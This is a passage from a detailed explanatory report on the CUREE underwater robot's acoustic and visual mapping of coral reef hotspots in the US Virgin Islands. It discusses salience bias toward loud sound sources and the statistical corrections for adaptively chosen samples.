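McCammon, Jamieson and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Biological Hotspots with a Passively Listening AUV*, explain how they turn these recordings into a map:

1. CUREE stops its thrusters and drifts for 10 to 15 seconds while four hydrophones record. They are on the ends of 30 cm arms, and the widest gap between them is 89 cm.
2. Software cuts the recording into slices of 0.1 seconds and finds the direction of the strongest sound in each slice.
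3. It summarises all the slices from that stop as a few main directions, each with a weight and a spread.
4. It combines the directions from many stops into a map of where the sounds probably come from.

The software finds a sound's direction by beamforming, which uses tiny differences in when the sound reaches each hydrophone. Sound travels through seawater at about 1,500 m per second, so if a shrimp snaps directly to one side of the robot, the sound reaches the nearer of two hydrophones 89 cm apart about 0.6 milliseconds before the other. If the shrimp is straight ahead, the sound reaches both at once, and if it is 30° to one side, the difference is 0.3 milliseconds.

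For each possible direction θ, the software undoes the delays that a sound from θ would have had, adds the four signals together and measures the power of the sum. The signals reinforce each other if θ is right and partly cancel if it is wrong. In symbols, the software looks for the θ that maximises

a(θ)ᴴ R a(θ)

where a(θ) contains the expected delays, R contains how closely each pair of hydrophone signals matches during the slice, and H is a standard matrix operation, the conjugate transpose. This version of the technique, the Bartlett beamformer, handles one frequency at a time, while the sounds of reef animals cover a range. McCammon and colleagues therefore run it at ten frequencies between 5 and 20 kHz, the range they expect from snapping shrimp, and average the results.

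A 15-second stop produces about 150 slices. The software keeps only the strongest direction from each slice, so a faint animal counts only when no louder sound masks it. If 90 slices point roughly north-east and 60 roughly west, the software fits a mixture of two bell curves to these directions, one centred on north-east with a weight of 0.6 and one centred on west with a weight of 0.4. The more scattered the directions, the wider the curve. The software determines the number of curves from the data. It treats all the sources as being on the seabed, so it ignores how far up or down each sound came from.

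A direction alone does not give a distance, so the robot has to move. If the sound is to the north-east at one stop and to the north-west at a second stop 10 m east of the first, the two lines cross 5 m east and 5 m north of the first stop. The software divides the reef into 10 cm cells. After each stop, it updates the probability that each cell contains a sound source, based on how well the cell lines up with the measured directions and how far away it is. The probabilities are highest where lines from many stops cross. Simpler methods that follow one identifiable source at a time aren't feasible on a reef where many animals make nearly identical snaps.

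### Matching sound to habitat

CUREE photographs the seabed as it travels, and software sorts the images into habitat types without any labelled examples. The software corrects the colours, then reduces each image to small features, such as texture, hue or brightness. A program called ROST groups features that often appear together, in the same image and in neighbouring places, into topics. Pale hues with little texture might form one topic, and dark, rough patches another. ROST can also steer a robot's exploration, but here it only makes a map. It doesn't name the topics, so someone has to look at the pictures to see that a certain topic is rocky coral.

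The last step uses linear regression to find the topic weights that best reproduce the sound map. If rocky coral has a weight of 0.9 and sand has a weight of 0.1, a cell that is 70% coral and 30% sand has a predicted sound level of 0.66. A high weight means the sound tends to come from places with that habitat. McCammon and colleagues chose regression over a Gaussian process because it needs much less computation.

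In an earlier, simpler trial, Girdhar and colleagues counted the snaps at each stop without working out their direction. They used 50 ten-second stops and 9,370 images from Joel's Shoal, a reef in the US Virgin Islands. Only the rocky coral topic had a positive weight. They took this as support for the idea that snapping shrimp prefer dense coral, but said that more experiments were needed.

### Testing the sound map

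To measure the accuracy of the sound map, McCammon and colleagues put an underwater loudspeaker on a sandy seabed and played either artificial chirps or a recording of a healthy reef. CUREE followed a figure of eight with loops 8 m across and the speaker in the middle of one loop, so it was never much more than 12 m away. The direction estimates from a single stop were scattered, with an average spread of about 45° for the Bartlett beamformer. But after the software combined all the stops, its estimate of the speaker's position was off by 1.7 m. Three other beamformers had errors between 1.2 and 2.2 m. The most accurate of them had a wider spread of directions, and the team chose Bartlett as a compromise.

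Locating one loudspeaker on flat sand is easier than locating sounds on a reef, which has many sources at once and coral and rock that reflect sound. Even in this easier case, the error was about 17 times the width of a map cell, so the fine grid makes the sound map look more precise than it is. None of the four beamformers was accurate to less than a metre in these tests, although a Woods Hole project page, *Autonomous Discovery of Biological Hotspots with Audio-Visual AUV*, describes the system that way. The description may be true of the camera maps or of later versions.

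The team then ran 17 surveys on three reefs around the island of St. John. Seven were at Joel's Shoal, a compact reef about 30 m across and almost surrounded by sand. Six were at Booby Rock, a larger reef with a 5 m cliff on its eastern edge, and four were at Tektite, a patchwork of coral, seagrass and sand. Some surveys covered a square 20 to 30 m wide in parallel lines. Others were longer and sampled more habitats without covering the whole area. Five of these longer surveys repeated the same 300 m path at Booby Rock.

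At Joel's Shoal, most of the sound came from the rocky coral in the middle of the reef. Surveys of the other reefs gave similar results. At Booby Rock, the loudest areas were shallow and covered in coral. McCammon and colleagues conclude that CUREE autonomously identified the habitat that snapping shrimp prefer.

The surveys show that sound in the shrimp band comes mainly from rocky coral, and the repeated path at Booby Rock makes a chance result unlikely. The team did not count the shrimp, but inferred their presence from studies that had found them in similar places elsewhere. The software worked out the link between sound and habitat by itself, but people planned every route in advance, so the robot did not choose where to go. Using the sound map to plan routes was still future work.

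The loud areas are also not necessarily hotspots of biological activity in general. The beamformer used sound from 5 to 20 kHz, and most fish calls are below 1 kHz, so a reef with many calling fish but few shrimp would look quiet on this map.

### Counting fish at the pillar coral

In May 2026, McCammon and colleagues published a larger study in *Science Robotics*, based on three expeditions to Joel's Shoal between 2022 and 2024. According to Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution's *Autonomous underwater robot discovers hidden coral reef "hotspots"* (2026), the robot combines visual fish surveys, acoustic mapping, homing in on sounds, and following animals that might lead it to a hotspot. Across the three expeditions, it repeatedly identified the same hotspot around a large pillar coral, where fish density was nearly 25 times higher than on the rest of the reef.

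An earlier paper from the same group, *Robot Goes Fishing* (Yang, Cai and colleagues, 2023), shows how such a count works. In November 2022, CUREE covered a 12 m square of Joel's Shoal in parallel lines, 2 m above the bottom, and took 13,236 images in 36 minutes. People marked the fish in 312 of them, and the team trained a detector on these to count fish in the rest. The pillar coral and a soft coral above an overhang stood out. Both are in rugged parts of the reef, where fish can shelter, but ruggedness did not fully predict where the fish were.

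The detector was much less reliable on a new reef. On a standard scale from 0 to 1, it scored 0.91 at Joel's Shoal, in a test that included its own training images. The next day it scored 0.23 at Tektite, 1.5 km away, in similar conditions. A detector trained only on about 210,000 images from public collections scored 0.01 at Joel's Shoal, perhaps because many of those images came from baited, forward-facing cameras. So a team that takes CUREE to an unexplored reef will probably have to label fish by hand before it can trust the counts. Tektite also had no distinct hotspot like the one at Joel's Shoal, because although more fish appeared over coral than over sand, they were spread among many patches.

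Yang and colleagues use their counts only to compare places within one survey, because the same fish can appear in many images and many fish are only a few pixels wide from a height of 2 m. Detector errors can also distort this comparison. The real contrast between coral and sand is larger than the map shows if the detector misses fish more often against coral than against sand, and smaller if it mistakes bits of coral for fish.

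Even an accurate density would not measure biodiversity, because the 2023 detector had a single category, fish, and counted a hundred fish of one species the same as a hundred fish of fifty species. A hotspot with a high density can also contain only a minority of the reef's fish. If it covers 1% of the reef and has 25 times the density of everywhere else, it contains about a fifth of them.

The acoustic data also showed raised activity around the pillar coral, but over a much larger area than the fish data did. The shrimp may be more widespread than the fish. But errors in the measured directions also make a sound source appear spread out on the map, and it is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from these errors.

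Woods Hole describes Joel's Shoal as a healthy reef, but a caption in the 2024 paper describes the pillar coral as dead. Fish and shrimp may be attracted to its shape, whether or not it is alive. That would make it a good place to find animals, but an abundance of animals does not necessarily mean the coral is healthy.

### Homing in on a sound

At Joel's Shoal, someone had to decide where CUREE would survey. For a new reef, the team added a homing behaviour that adjusts the robot's course according to the intensity and direction of the sound. This makes CUREE fully adaptive, because its recordings now determine where it goes.

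The team tested whether the robot could home in on recorded reef sound from a loudspeaker, and then on the natural sound of Joel's Shoal. It tracked the loudspeaker from up to 80 m away, and Discover Wildlife's *Underwater robot stalks barracuda for 10 minutes* (2026) quotes the study as reporting that it reached the speaker every time. On the reef, the robot reached natural hotspots over distances of 30 m, including the area around the pillar coral.

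The 80 m figure depends on how loudly the team played the recording, so the 30 m figure is a better guide to performance on a real reef. But Joel's Shoal is easy to home in on because it is a small, noisy patch surrounded by quieter sand. At Tektite, where many coral patches are scattered over a larger area, a robot might reach the nearest or loudest patch and stop there.

The pillar coral is a good test because the camera surveys independently found many fish there. A successful run shows that following reef sound can lead the robot to a place with many fish. It doesn't show how often the robot would miss quiet places that also have many fish. To find that out, someone would have to survey the quiet parts of the reef just as carefully.

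CUREE can also use more specific sounds than the general crackle. The team has a detector that picks up fish calls from up to 25 m away. A biologist could use it to have the robot search for one species, if that species makes a known call.

### Following a barracuda

Top predators may know where prey gathers, so the team also tried having CUREE follow one. In the first version, described by Girdhar and colleagues, a person draws a box around an animal in the camera image, and a tracking program finds the animal again in each new frame. The robot turns and rises or sinks to keep the box in the middle of the image. It cannot measure distance directly, so it moves closer when the box gets narrower and backs away when it gets wider. A barracuda looks much narrower from behind than from the side, so CUREE followed more closely when the fish was swimming away, which nobody had planned.

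In that trial near Tektite, CUREE followed a barracuda for five minutes and a stingray for three. The tracker sometimes switched to a small fish accompanying the stingray, and CUREE found the stingray again only when the fish returned to it.

The 2026 study reports a longer chase at Joel's Shoal, where CUREE followed a barracuda for 9 minutes and 55 seconds over 296 m, averaging about 0.5 m per second. The robot was fully autonomous for 8 minutes and 59 seconds, or 91% of the time, which is a good result for a fast animal in front of a complicated background. But according to Popular Science's *It's a barracuda! It's a shrimp! It's a robot helping coral reefs*, a human diver started the tracking and had to lock the robot back onto the fish several times. Without the diver, the track would probably have ended much earlier.

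The barracuda swam to a hotspot, then went back to a place where it had earlier startled a large snapper. The researchers propose that places a predator keeps returning to could be ecologically important. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but one ten-minute track can't test it. Distinguishing favourite feeding grounds from places a barracuda happens to pass would require many tracks of several animals and a comparison with places they ignored. The robot's presence might also affect the route. Discover Wildlife reports that the chase revealed a previously unknown hotspot, but Woods Hole's announcement doesn't describe it as new.

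### Why combine sound and vision

McCammon and colleagues argue that sound and vision make up for each other's weaknesses. Hydrophones pick up animals tens of metres away, including hidden and camouflaged ones, but reef noise makes it hard to locate activity precisely by sound. Cameras can show which species are present and exactly where they are, but only at close range. A robot can therefore use sound to choose a destination and cameras to check what is there.

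Water samples contain DNA from many species, but analysing them in a laboratory takes too long for a robot that needs to decide where to go next. Sonar can measure the amount of life in the water, but it is expensive and uses a lot of power for a small vehicle.

The argument is convincing for false alarms. If CUREE follows a noise to a rattling mooring chain, its cameras will show that there are no fish. The cameras are less help when the robot misses a quiet place that is full of life, because it never goes there to film. A full camera survey of the reef would find some of these places, but then the robot wouldn't need sound to guide it.

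The two senses also detect different animals. The cameras can't confirm a high number of snapping shrimp because the shrimp are out of sight, but they can confirm that there are fish in the same place. At the pillar coral, the agreement between sound and video suggests that shrimp and fish are both attracted to rugged structure. It doesn't show whether they occur together on other kinds of reef, as they would need to for shrimp noise to be a reliable sign of other animals there.

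### Reef sound as an indicator of biodiversity

Researchers differ on how far to trust sound as a proxy for biodiversity. *Visualization and quantification of coral reef soundscapes using CoralSoundExplorer software* describes biological sound as a reliable proxy. Scientists at the Australian Institute of Marine Science (AIMS) have found that sound varies a lot between reef habitats and can reflect subtle differences in the animals that live there. Mooney, who also worked on CUREE, and colleagues recommend caution with the acoustic indices in use in 2020. They point to an early comparison of mud, gravel and a rocky cliff in which the indices differed between sites. The researchers in that study attributed the differences to snapping shrimp and had not measured biodiversity.

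Some of the best evidence linking shrimp noise to coral cover and diversity comes from Singapore. Vishnu, Too and colleagues (2025), in *Passive Acoustic Monitoring of Noisy Coral Reefs*, left recorders at ten reef sites for about a month at a time over two years, while divers measured what was growing along 20 m lines. Sites with more frequent snaps had more live coral (correlation 0.81), more coral species (0.84) and less algae (−0.87). Averaged over all the sites, snap rates and coral cover also rose and fell together over time. The evidence for this is weaker, because divers surveyed each site only one to three times and the researchers filled in the values between surveys.

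In *Highlighting the resilience potential of marine protected areas*, Raick, Parmentier and colleagues (2025) compared recordings from 2015 and 2021 of eight reefs around Moorea, French Polynesia. The high-frequency noise of invertebrates was strongly correlated with changes in coral cover. They recommend including measurements of this noise in long-term monitoring, alongside the usual dive surveys.

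Both studies support using shrimp noise to compare whole reefs or to follow one reef over years, but CUREE compares places a few metres apart on the same reef, using a few seconds of sound from each. A reef with more coral may have both more shrimp and more species overall, even if its noisiest spot isn't the one with the most species. The pillar coral also shows that, at this scale, noise doesn't always match the amount of living coral. In Singapore, the measurements covered corals, algae and animals fixed to the seabed, so even there the link between noise and the number of fish species is indirect.

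Fish calls should be a more direct sign of fish, but they are harder to use. In Singapore, sound levels varied between sites by about 25 decibels in the fish band, compared with 6 in the shrimp band, mainly because of ships and tidal currents. Vishnu and colleagues trained a neural network to remove this noise. Doing so changed the correlation between the number of coral species and a common index of how much the sound fluctuates from −0.41 to 0.46. A robot that steered towards high values of the raw index would have headed for reefs with fewer coral species. Even after the noise was removed, overall loudness in the fish band had a correlation of only 0.51 with live coral cover over time, and no reliable correlation between sites.

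Whether louder sites have more or fewer species can also depend on the habitat. Around offshore wind farms, *Passive acoustic monitoring (PAM) to assess benthic communities* found quieter recordings where the seabed had more species. The sounds probably came from nearby fish and mobile invertebrates rather than the seabed animals the researchers had counted. Although the study was not on a coral reef, it shows why a robot should not assume that louder sites have more species when it moves to a new environment.

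A robot that homes in on sound intensity alone ignores most of what it could learn from a recording. *Unlocking the soundscape of coral reefs with artificial intelligence* tested whether software could tell which type of reef habitat a recording came from. In three datasets, the best single acoustic index clearly identified only 5 to 13% of the recordings, while the weakest machine-learning classifiers got 47 to 58% right.

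To identify species by sound, biologists need to know which animal makes which sound, and for most reef fish they don't. In *Deciphering complex coral reef soundscapes with spatial audio and 360° video*, Dantzker, Duggan and colleagues (2025) combine directional sound with 360° video to see which fish is calling. They have used this method to build the largest collection so far of identified natural fish sounds, and have shown that the collection can help decipher an ordinary recording. With a good enough collection, a robot could count the species it hears instead of measuring how loud they are, though it would still miss species that make no sound.

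All of these measures can depend on when the recording is made. The Singapore shrimp were loudest from 4 to 7 in the morning and from 6 to 9 in the evening. *Moonlight-driven biological choruses in Hawaiian coral reefs* traces changes in reef sound to the moon. At Moorea, Raick and colleagues found that fish were about 4 decibels louder at night in 2021 than in 2015, but found no difference by day. A fixed recorder can average over such cycles by running for weeks, but CUREE's detailed sound map of Joel's Shoal came from 56 stops of ten seconds each, a little over nine minutes of sound.

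## Why a signal-seeking robot favours the loudest source

A robot that steers by sound tends to end up at the loudest place within range, and loudness may have little to do with what the scientists want to know. In *Ground-truthing daily and lunar patterns of coral reef fish call rates*, Ferguson, Jensen and colleagues (2022) compared sound levels with the number of fish calls at Tektite, one of the reefs where CUREE has worked. Two analysts marked individual calls by hand in samples from eight days of recordings. The typical call lasted 0.13 seconds and was so faint that it would take about 204 of them in a minute to double the sound energy, a rise of 3 decibels (dB), but the analysts counted only about 150 a minute at the busiest time. They found no significant correlation between the number of calls and the sound level, even in the frequency band that fish use.

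The study used a single recorder, so it shows how sound varied over time but not from place to place. Even so, a robot that treated loudness at Tektite as a sign of calling fish would mostly have been responding to other sounds.

### What counts as salience bias

Salience bias is the tendency of a signal-seeking robot to favour easily detected sources over faint ones that matter as much. A test for this bias compares two sources that contribute equally to the target quantity and are equally hard to reach. The robot is biased if it is more likely to visit the one with the stronger signal. The bias is worse if the robot is more likely to visit the stronger source even when that source contributes less.

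The condition about energy use is needed because a nearby source is usually easier to detect and also takes less energy to reach. A robot that goes to one first may just be saving its battery.

Whether a robot is biased depends on what it is meant to measure. Suppose two coral heads shelter 50 fish each, and one is also noisy with snapping shrimp. If biologists want to measure fish density, the two heads matter equally, and a robot that always goes to the noisy one has a salience bias. If they want to find the shrimp, going to the noisy one is correct.

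Salience bias is different from sensor error. A faulty hydrophone might read 110 dB when the true level is 100 dB, and calibration would fix that. Salience bias remains even after perfect calibration, because the robot treats accurate readings as a measure of importance.

A robot that favours the strongest signal isn't showing salience bias if its task is to find the maximum. When the PLUMES boat looked for the shallowest coral head off Barbados, the deeper heads did matter less to the biologists. One way to check for the bias is to imagine telling the scientists about both the louder and the quieter source and asking which they would have visited.

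Faint sources can be important. Ferguson and colleagues suggest that many reef fish may call softly so that their neighbours can hear them without revealing their position to predators.

### Distance and loudness

Acousticians describe an underwater source by its level at a distance of 1 m. Every 10 dB is a tenfold increase in power. In open water, sound spreads out in a growing sphere, and if absorption is negligible

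received level = source level − 20 log₁₀ r

where r is the distance in metres. A 150 dB source 100 m away therefore arrives at 150 − 40 = 110 dB. A 120 dB source only 10 m away arrives at 120 − 20 = 100 dB. The distant source delivers ten times the power, so it would take ten of the quiet callers, all 10 m away and all calling at once, to match it.

Fish would rarely do that. At Tektite's average daytime rate of about 60 calls a minute, 0.13-second calls would fill at most 8 seconds of each minute.

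The distant, louder source could have an even larger advantage on a reef, where the surface and the seabed limit how far sound spreads up and down. In the extreme case, sound spreads only sideways, and the 20 in the formula becomes 10. The distant source then arrives at 130 dB and the near one at 110 dB, so it takes a hundred quiet callers to match the loud one. Rough coral also blocks and scatters sound, so neither formula will be exact.

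### What the software leaves out

Software can widen the gap between loud and quiet sources before the robot makes any decision. CUREE's software, for instance, keeps only the strongest direction in each 0.1-second slice of sound. If two sources hum steadily and one has half the power of the other, a map that divided the sound by power would give the weaker source a third of the total. The strongest-direction rule gives it almost nothing, because the other source is stronger in nearly every slice.

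The rule works better for intermittent sources, but it still distorts their proportions. Suppose one patch of reef produces 30 loud snaps a second at random times and another produces 10 fainter ones. A slice has a 95% chance of containing at least one loud snap, so the fainter patch can win only the remaining 5% of slices. It gets about 3% of the votes, although it produces a quarter of the snaps.

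The frequency band determines which species the robot can target. CUREE's direction-finding used 5 to 20 kHz, far above most fish calls. McCammon and colleagues say they picked snapping shrimp "due to their ubiquity and ease of detection". That is a sensible way to test a new system, but it made the robot's first target the most conspicuous animal on the reef.

A frequency band chosen for fish can also exclude some fish sounds. In Singapore, Vishnu and colleagues used a band of 100 Hz to 1 kHz. In *Knock knock, who's there?*, Lancaster, Mouy and colleagues (2025) recorded rockfish off British Columbia and found that the short knocks of vermilion rockfish were strongest at about 86 Hz, while those of canary and black rockfish peaked at around 350 Hz. A robot using the Singapore band there would miss the strongest part of the vermilion rockfish's knock but still detect the knocks of the other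 two species.

The statistics behind a map can have a similar effect. Mo-Bjørkelund, Majaneva and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-vehicle adaptive 3D mapping for targeted ocean sampling*, sent two AUVs to look for algae in a fjord in Svalbard. The vehicles scored each possible waypoint by adding a multiple of the predicted chlorophyll to a multiple of its variance, with another term to keep the vehicles apart. As in the simulations by Kemna and colleagues, the software modelled the logarithm of chlorophyll, which makes the uncertainty depend on the predicted value:

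variance = y² × (eᵛ − 1)

where y is the predicted chlorophyll and v is the variance of its logarithm. Take two places with the same v of 0.25, one with a predicted chlorophyll of 10 and the other of 2. Their variances are 28.4 and 1.1. The brighter place gets 25 times the bonus for being uncertain, although in relative terms the software is equally unsure about both. To earn the same bonus, the fainter place would need a v of about 2.1.

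Mo-Bjørkelund and colleagues point out that planners have to account for this dependence. Operators can change the two multipliers, but raising the one for uncertainty won't necessarily send a vehicle to water where the signal is faint.

### How each move reinforces the choice

A source gets louder as the robot approaches it, which can turn a slight preference into a strong one. Suppose two equally loud patches are 100 m apart and the robot starts between them, 45 m from patch A and 55 m from patch B. With spherical spreading, A is 1.7 dB louder at the robot. After the robot moves 20 m towards A, the difference grows to 9.5 dB. After another 20 m it is nearly 26 dB, so A appears hundreds of times more powerful than B in the latest recording, even though the patches are equally loud.

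CUREE's direction estimates also scattered less in the loudspeaker tests when it recorded closer to the speaker. So a robot that approaches a source gets a stronger signal and a more precise bearing, but no better information about anything else. Thruster noise also prevents a robot like CUREE from recording anything useful on the way.

A map can break this cycle if its software accounts for distance and rewards visits to uncertain places. Patch B would remain highly uncertain, so the robot might eventually choose it. In the Svalbard system, the uncertainty of a measurement also grows with age, which favours return visits to places the vehicles have left. However, the y² in the variance makes this effect stronger for bright places. A robot that simply homes in on intensity has no mechanism to make it leave the source it has chosen.

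### Hard cases

CUREE's engineers tested whether the robot could home in on a loudspeaker playing reef sound, so in that test the speaker was the right destination. On a biodiversity survey, heading for the speaker would be an extreme case of salience bias, because a speaker has no animals of its own and even a poor patch of coral has some. This could happen in practice, since biologists have put speakers on degraded reefs to encourage coral larvae to settle. WHOI's project page *Fish Call Detection* (2024) notes that sound can attract fish as well as larvae, so after some months the speaker might have real life around it, and the robot's choice would be harder to classify as bias.

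Noisy boats are a much more common problem. Vishnu and colleagues give source levels of 130 to 160 dB for small craft and up to 200 dB or more for large or fast ships. By the spherical formula, a 200 dB ship 10 km away arrives at 120 dB, as loud as a 120 dB fish 1 m from the hydrophone. Most ship noise is between 10 Hz and 1 kHz, which covers nearly all of the fish band. The shrimp band is largely free of ship noise, so engineers have a good reason to use it even though it also excludes fish.

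Of ten reef sites in Singapore, only three had a morning and evening chorus visible in the raw fish-band recordings. These three had little ship traffic nearby and the lowest sound levels of the ten, so a robot that ranked the sites by loudness in that band would have put them at the bottom.

Whether it matters that a robot misses a rare, quiet species depends on what the biologists are counting. If they want the total number of fish, missing ten individuals of a rare species does little harm. If they want the number of species, those ten matter as much as ten thousand damselfish, and a robot that favours abundance or noise will be badly biased. A listening robot cannot find silent species such as corals at all, which is one reason Chen and colleagues give their search robot an image of the species it should look for.

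Other animals are silent only at certain times. Ferguson and colleagues counted about 81 calls a minute at dawn, 79 at dusk, 60 by day and 65 at night. They warn against relying on short daytime recordings, since the calling changed over the eight days while the fish community presumably stayed much the same. According to the WHOI page, fish calls made up of pulses peak at dawn and dusk, while tonal calls are more frequent at night. A robot that samples by day is therefore biased against tonal callers. If they aren't calling, changing the robot's objective won't help, and it has to go out at another time.

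Loudness was also a misleading guide to the number of calls at Tektite. The average level in the fish band was more than 4 dB lower at night than by day, although the analysts found about as many calls. Ferguson and colleagues suspect that the difference came from wind-driven waves, or from a few kinds of call too close to the background level for an analyst to pick out.

A route that favours the brightest patch in a chlorophyll map may not be biased. Mo-Bjørkelund and colleagues wanted to find the depth of the highest chlorophyll so that a crewed boat could sample it, and fainter water is less useful for that purpose. If someone wanted the total amount of algae in the fjord, a thin haze over a large area could matter more than one bright patch, and the same route would be biased. Separately, the AUVs measure fluorescence, which researchers have to check against chlorophyll in water samples.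 If a patch fluoresces more than its chlorophyll warrants, that is a measurement error, which would also affect a fixed survey.

### The noise trap

A robot that seeks novelty can still show salience bias. A loud source stops being new once the robot has visited it, but the robot can get stuck on anything that stays unpredictable. Suppose waves stir up sand in front of the camera, and the view is always one of 1,000 equally likely patterns. Under the simple novelty objective, each pattern scores about 10, no matter how many times the robot has seen it. An unfamiliar coral may also score 10 at first, but its score falls as the model learns to predict it, so the robot leaves the coral and stays with the sand.

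This is salience bias in which the signal is surprise. Machine-learning researchers call it the noisy-TV problem, after an imagined agent that stops exploring a maze when it finds a television showing static.

The usual fix is to reward the robot for how much it learns instead of how unpredictable the readings are. Suppose a Gaussian process model starts with a variance of 1 everywhere, and readings at one place have a noise variance of 4. After 16 readings there, the uncertainty about the place's true average has fallen to 0.2, but the next reading still has a predicted variance of 4.2. An unvisited quiet place with a noise variance of 0.1 has an uncertainty of 1 and a predicted variance of 1.1. A robot that goes where the next reading is least predictable will therefore stay at the noisy place indefinitely, while one that goes where it can learn most about the average will move to the quiet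 place.

This only works if the software can distinguish noise from patterns it hasn't learned yet. A model that assumes the same noise everywhere can't do that, and the robot has to spend some time at a noisy place to find out that it is noisy. A complicated pattern can also look like noise to a model that is too simple to learn it, so this method may steer the robot away from behaviour a biologist would want to see. A person can settle many such cases quickly, and WHOI's *A curious robot to expand coral reef research* describes a reef robot that asks researchers whether something new deserves more attention.

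### Listening for particular calls

The most direct way to correct for loudness is to count calls, so that a faint call counts as much as a loud one. In *Rapid detection of fish calls within diverse coral reef soundscapes*, McCammon, Formel and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network that marks fish calls on a spectrogram, a picture of how the energy at each frequency changes over time. The training recordings came from reefs in the US Virgin Islands, and the full dataset contained 55,015 hand-labelled calls in over 22 hours of sound. The network runs more than 25 times faster than real time. It scored up to 0.633 on mean average precision, a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed calls and false alarms. The call rates it found reflected earlier observations of fish and coral cover.

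According to WHOI's *'Fishial' recognition* (2025), the team was working on installing the network on CUREE. The network would help the robot ignore the boat's noise, since it learned to separate calls from background noise. But it wouldn't distinguish a loudspeaker playing genuine calls from the animals that make them.

Counting calls reduces the bias towards loud animals but doesn't remove it, because a call still has to be loud enough to detect. Suppose the network detects only calls that arrive at 90 dB or more. By the spherical formula, it can detect a 120 dB caller up to 32 m away and a 110 dB caller up to 10 m away, so the louder species is detectable across ten times the area. If the two species are equally common and call equally often, the robot will count ten times as many calls from the louder one. Correcting for this requires the source level of each species' calls, which biologists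 seldom know.

The hydrophone's position also affects how well it detects calls. Van Horn, Candelmo and colleagues (2025), in *Hydrophone placement yields high variability in detection of Epinephelus striatus calls*, found this even for a single species, the Nassau grouper, at a site where it gathers to spawn.

Counting calls also favours animals that call often. In two of the morning peaks at Tektite, most calls were of one type, a triple pulse, and Ferguson and colleagues think that a single species or even a single fish may have made them. If it was a single fish, a robot that counted calls would have overestimated how many fish were there.

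Biodiversity surveys need to identify the species that is calling, but the Virgin Islands network only distinguishes broad types of call. Lancaster and colleagues classified calls by species. Over 20 days at two sites, they first matched 1,107 calls to eight species, using an array of hydrophones to locate each sound and cameras to see which fish was there. They then trained a classifier on 47 features of each sound, such as duration and peak frequency. It identified the species correctly for 80% of knocks and 88% of grunts.

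These are good results for closely related fish, but the classifier is also biased towards species that are easy to record. Lancaster and colleagues had to leave out vermilion rockfish knocks and canary rockfish grunts because they had fewer than five samples of each. Their cameras ran from 6 am to 9 pm, so the collection could not include fish that call only in the middle of the night. A robot guided by such a classifier would be worst at recognising the rare and nocturnal species that a robot guided by loudness also misses.

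A method for detecting fish calls probably transfers between reefs more easily than one for identifying which fish made them. *A universal symphony* (Chapuis, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 120,000 fish calls, detected automatically in 144 hours of sound from six reef locations around the world. That is about 14 calls a minute, far fewer than the 60 to 80 a minute that the analysts counted at Tektite. Differences between the reefs may explain part of the gap, but an automatic detector may also miss many of the faintest calls.

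### Other remedies during the mission

A robot can also map many sources before it commits to one, as CUREE's software already does to some extent. A planner could then treat a weak source as a possible destination instead of as noise around a strong one. The map can contain only what the earlier processing kept, so the software would have to drop the strongest-direction rule or at least keep the second and third strongest directions too. Mapping also takes many stops. McCammon and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes an area small enough to cover completely. In an area that small, the robot has less need to choose. They plan to have CUREE balance the accuracy of the sound map against the time it spends filming hotspots.

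Checking with a second sensor, as CUREE does with its cameras, exposes false alarms but not what the robot missed in places it never visited. To find that, the robot also has to film or sample water in some places where the first sensor gave a low reading. The second sensor will have biases too, since cameras are better at detecting large fish in the open than small ones in crevices.

Another possibility is for the robot to discount loud sources it has already located. The software predicts how much sound should arrive from such a source, subtracts it and steers by what is left. The prediction must be very accurate. In the earlier example, the loud source arrives at 110 dB and the quiet caller at 100 dB, and together they make 110.4 dB. If the software overestimates the loud source by 0.4 dB, it subtracts the quiet caller too. Placing the loud source about 5 m too close would be enough to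 cause that error.

Several hydrophones used together can cancel sound from one direction and leave the rest. But four hydrophones can fully cancel at most three directions at any one frequency, and sound on a reef comes from all sides. A moving boat or a fluctuating chorus is even harder to subtract. If the robot treats a loud place as finished, it also risks missing a quiet species that lives right beside the shrimp.

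The simplest remedy is to reserve a fixed share of the stops for places the robot would not otherwise choose. Someone sets the share before the mission, and software picks the places at random, regardless of their scores. This method needs no model of what the robot is missing, so it works even when the map is badly wrong.

Reserving a fixed share of stops for random places takes time, and it is poor at finding small things. If CUREE had chosen 11 of its 56 stops at Joel's Shoal at random, about a fifth, the chance of at least one landing in a quiet hotspot covering 1% of the area would have been about 10%. For a neglected habitat covering 10% of the area, it would have been 69%. A fixed share is therefore a good safeguard against ignoring a whole type of habitat, but it will usually miss a single quiet coral head. The random stops also help scientists correct their estimates after the mission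 for the way the robot chose its route.

The fixed share of random stops is the only one of these remedies that doesn't require knowing in advance what makes the faint sources different. It would make sense to use it alongside a call detector, because the detector helps the robot recognise quiet animals and the random stops take it to places where it had no reason to expect any.

### If hotspots are the question

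Favouring the loudest source is reasonable if the scientists want hotspots, since by definition a crowded patch matters more in that search than an empty one. A team with one day on an unfamiliar reef may need only one good place to study, and following the noise could be the quickest way to find it. Tektite offers some support for this approach. Ferguson and colleagues chose the reef partly because earlier work had found it both richer in sound than nearby reefs and high in fish diversity.

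The robot, CUREE, looks for places with a lot of sound, but biologists want to find places with a lot of animals. Some crowded places are quiet, and the robot will tend to pass over them in favour of noisy ones with the same number of fish. Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution hopes that CUREE's maps will help to decide which parts of a reef to protect first. Even if every place on the map is a real animal hotspot, the map may leave out quiet ones, and other places may then be protected ahead of them only because they were easier to hear.

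## What can be concluded from data the robot chose to collect

Suppose a survey area has 100 cells. Ten of them hold 25 fish each and the other 90 hold one each, so the true mean is 3.4 fish per cell. A fish-seeking robot takes 20 samples, ten in the rich cells and ten in the poor ones. Its average count is 13, almost four times the true mean, even though every count is correct.

The robot sampled every rich cell but only one in nine of the poor ones. An analyst who knows this can divide each count by the chance that the robot would select that cell, which is 1 for a rich cell and 1/9 for a poor one. Each poor cell in the sample then represents nine poor cells, so the estimated total is 10 × 25 + 10 × 9 = 340 and the mean is 3.4 again. This method is called inverse-probability weighting. Zidek (2015), in *Comment on Article by Ferreira and Gamerman*, traces it to the statisticians Horvitz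 and Thompson in 1952.

Weighting fails for cells that had no chance of selection. Suppose the robot finds fish by sound, and five of the rich cells are silent, so it never goes there. The weighted total from the other cells is 5 × 25 + 90 = 215, and the estimated mean is 2.15, which is now too low. Weighting can't account for the 125 fish in the silent cells because the robot never counted them, and nothing in the data shows that they are missing.

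### Preferential sampling

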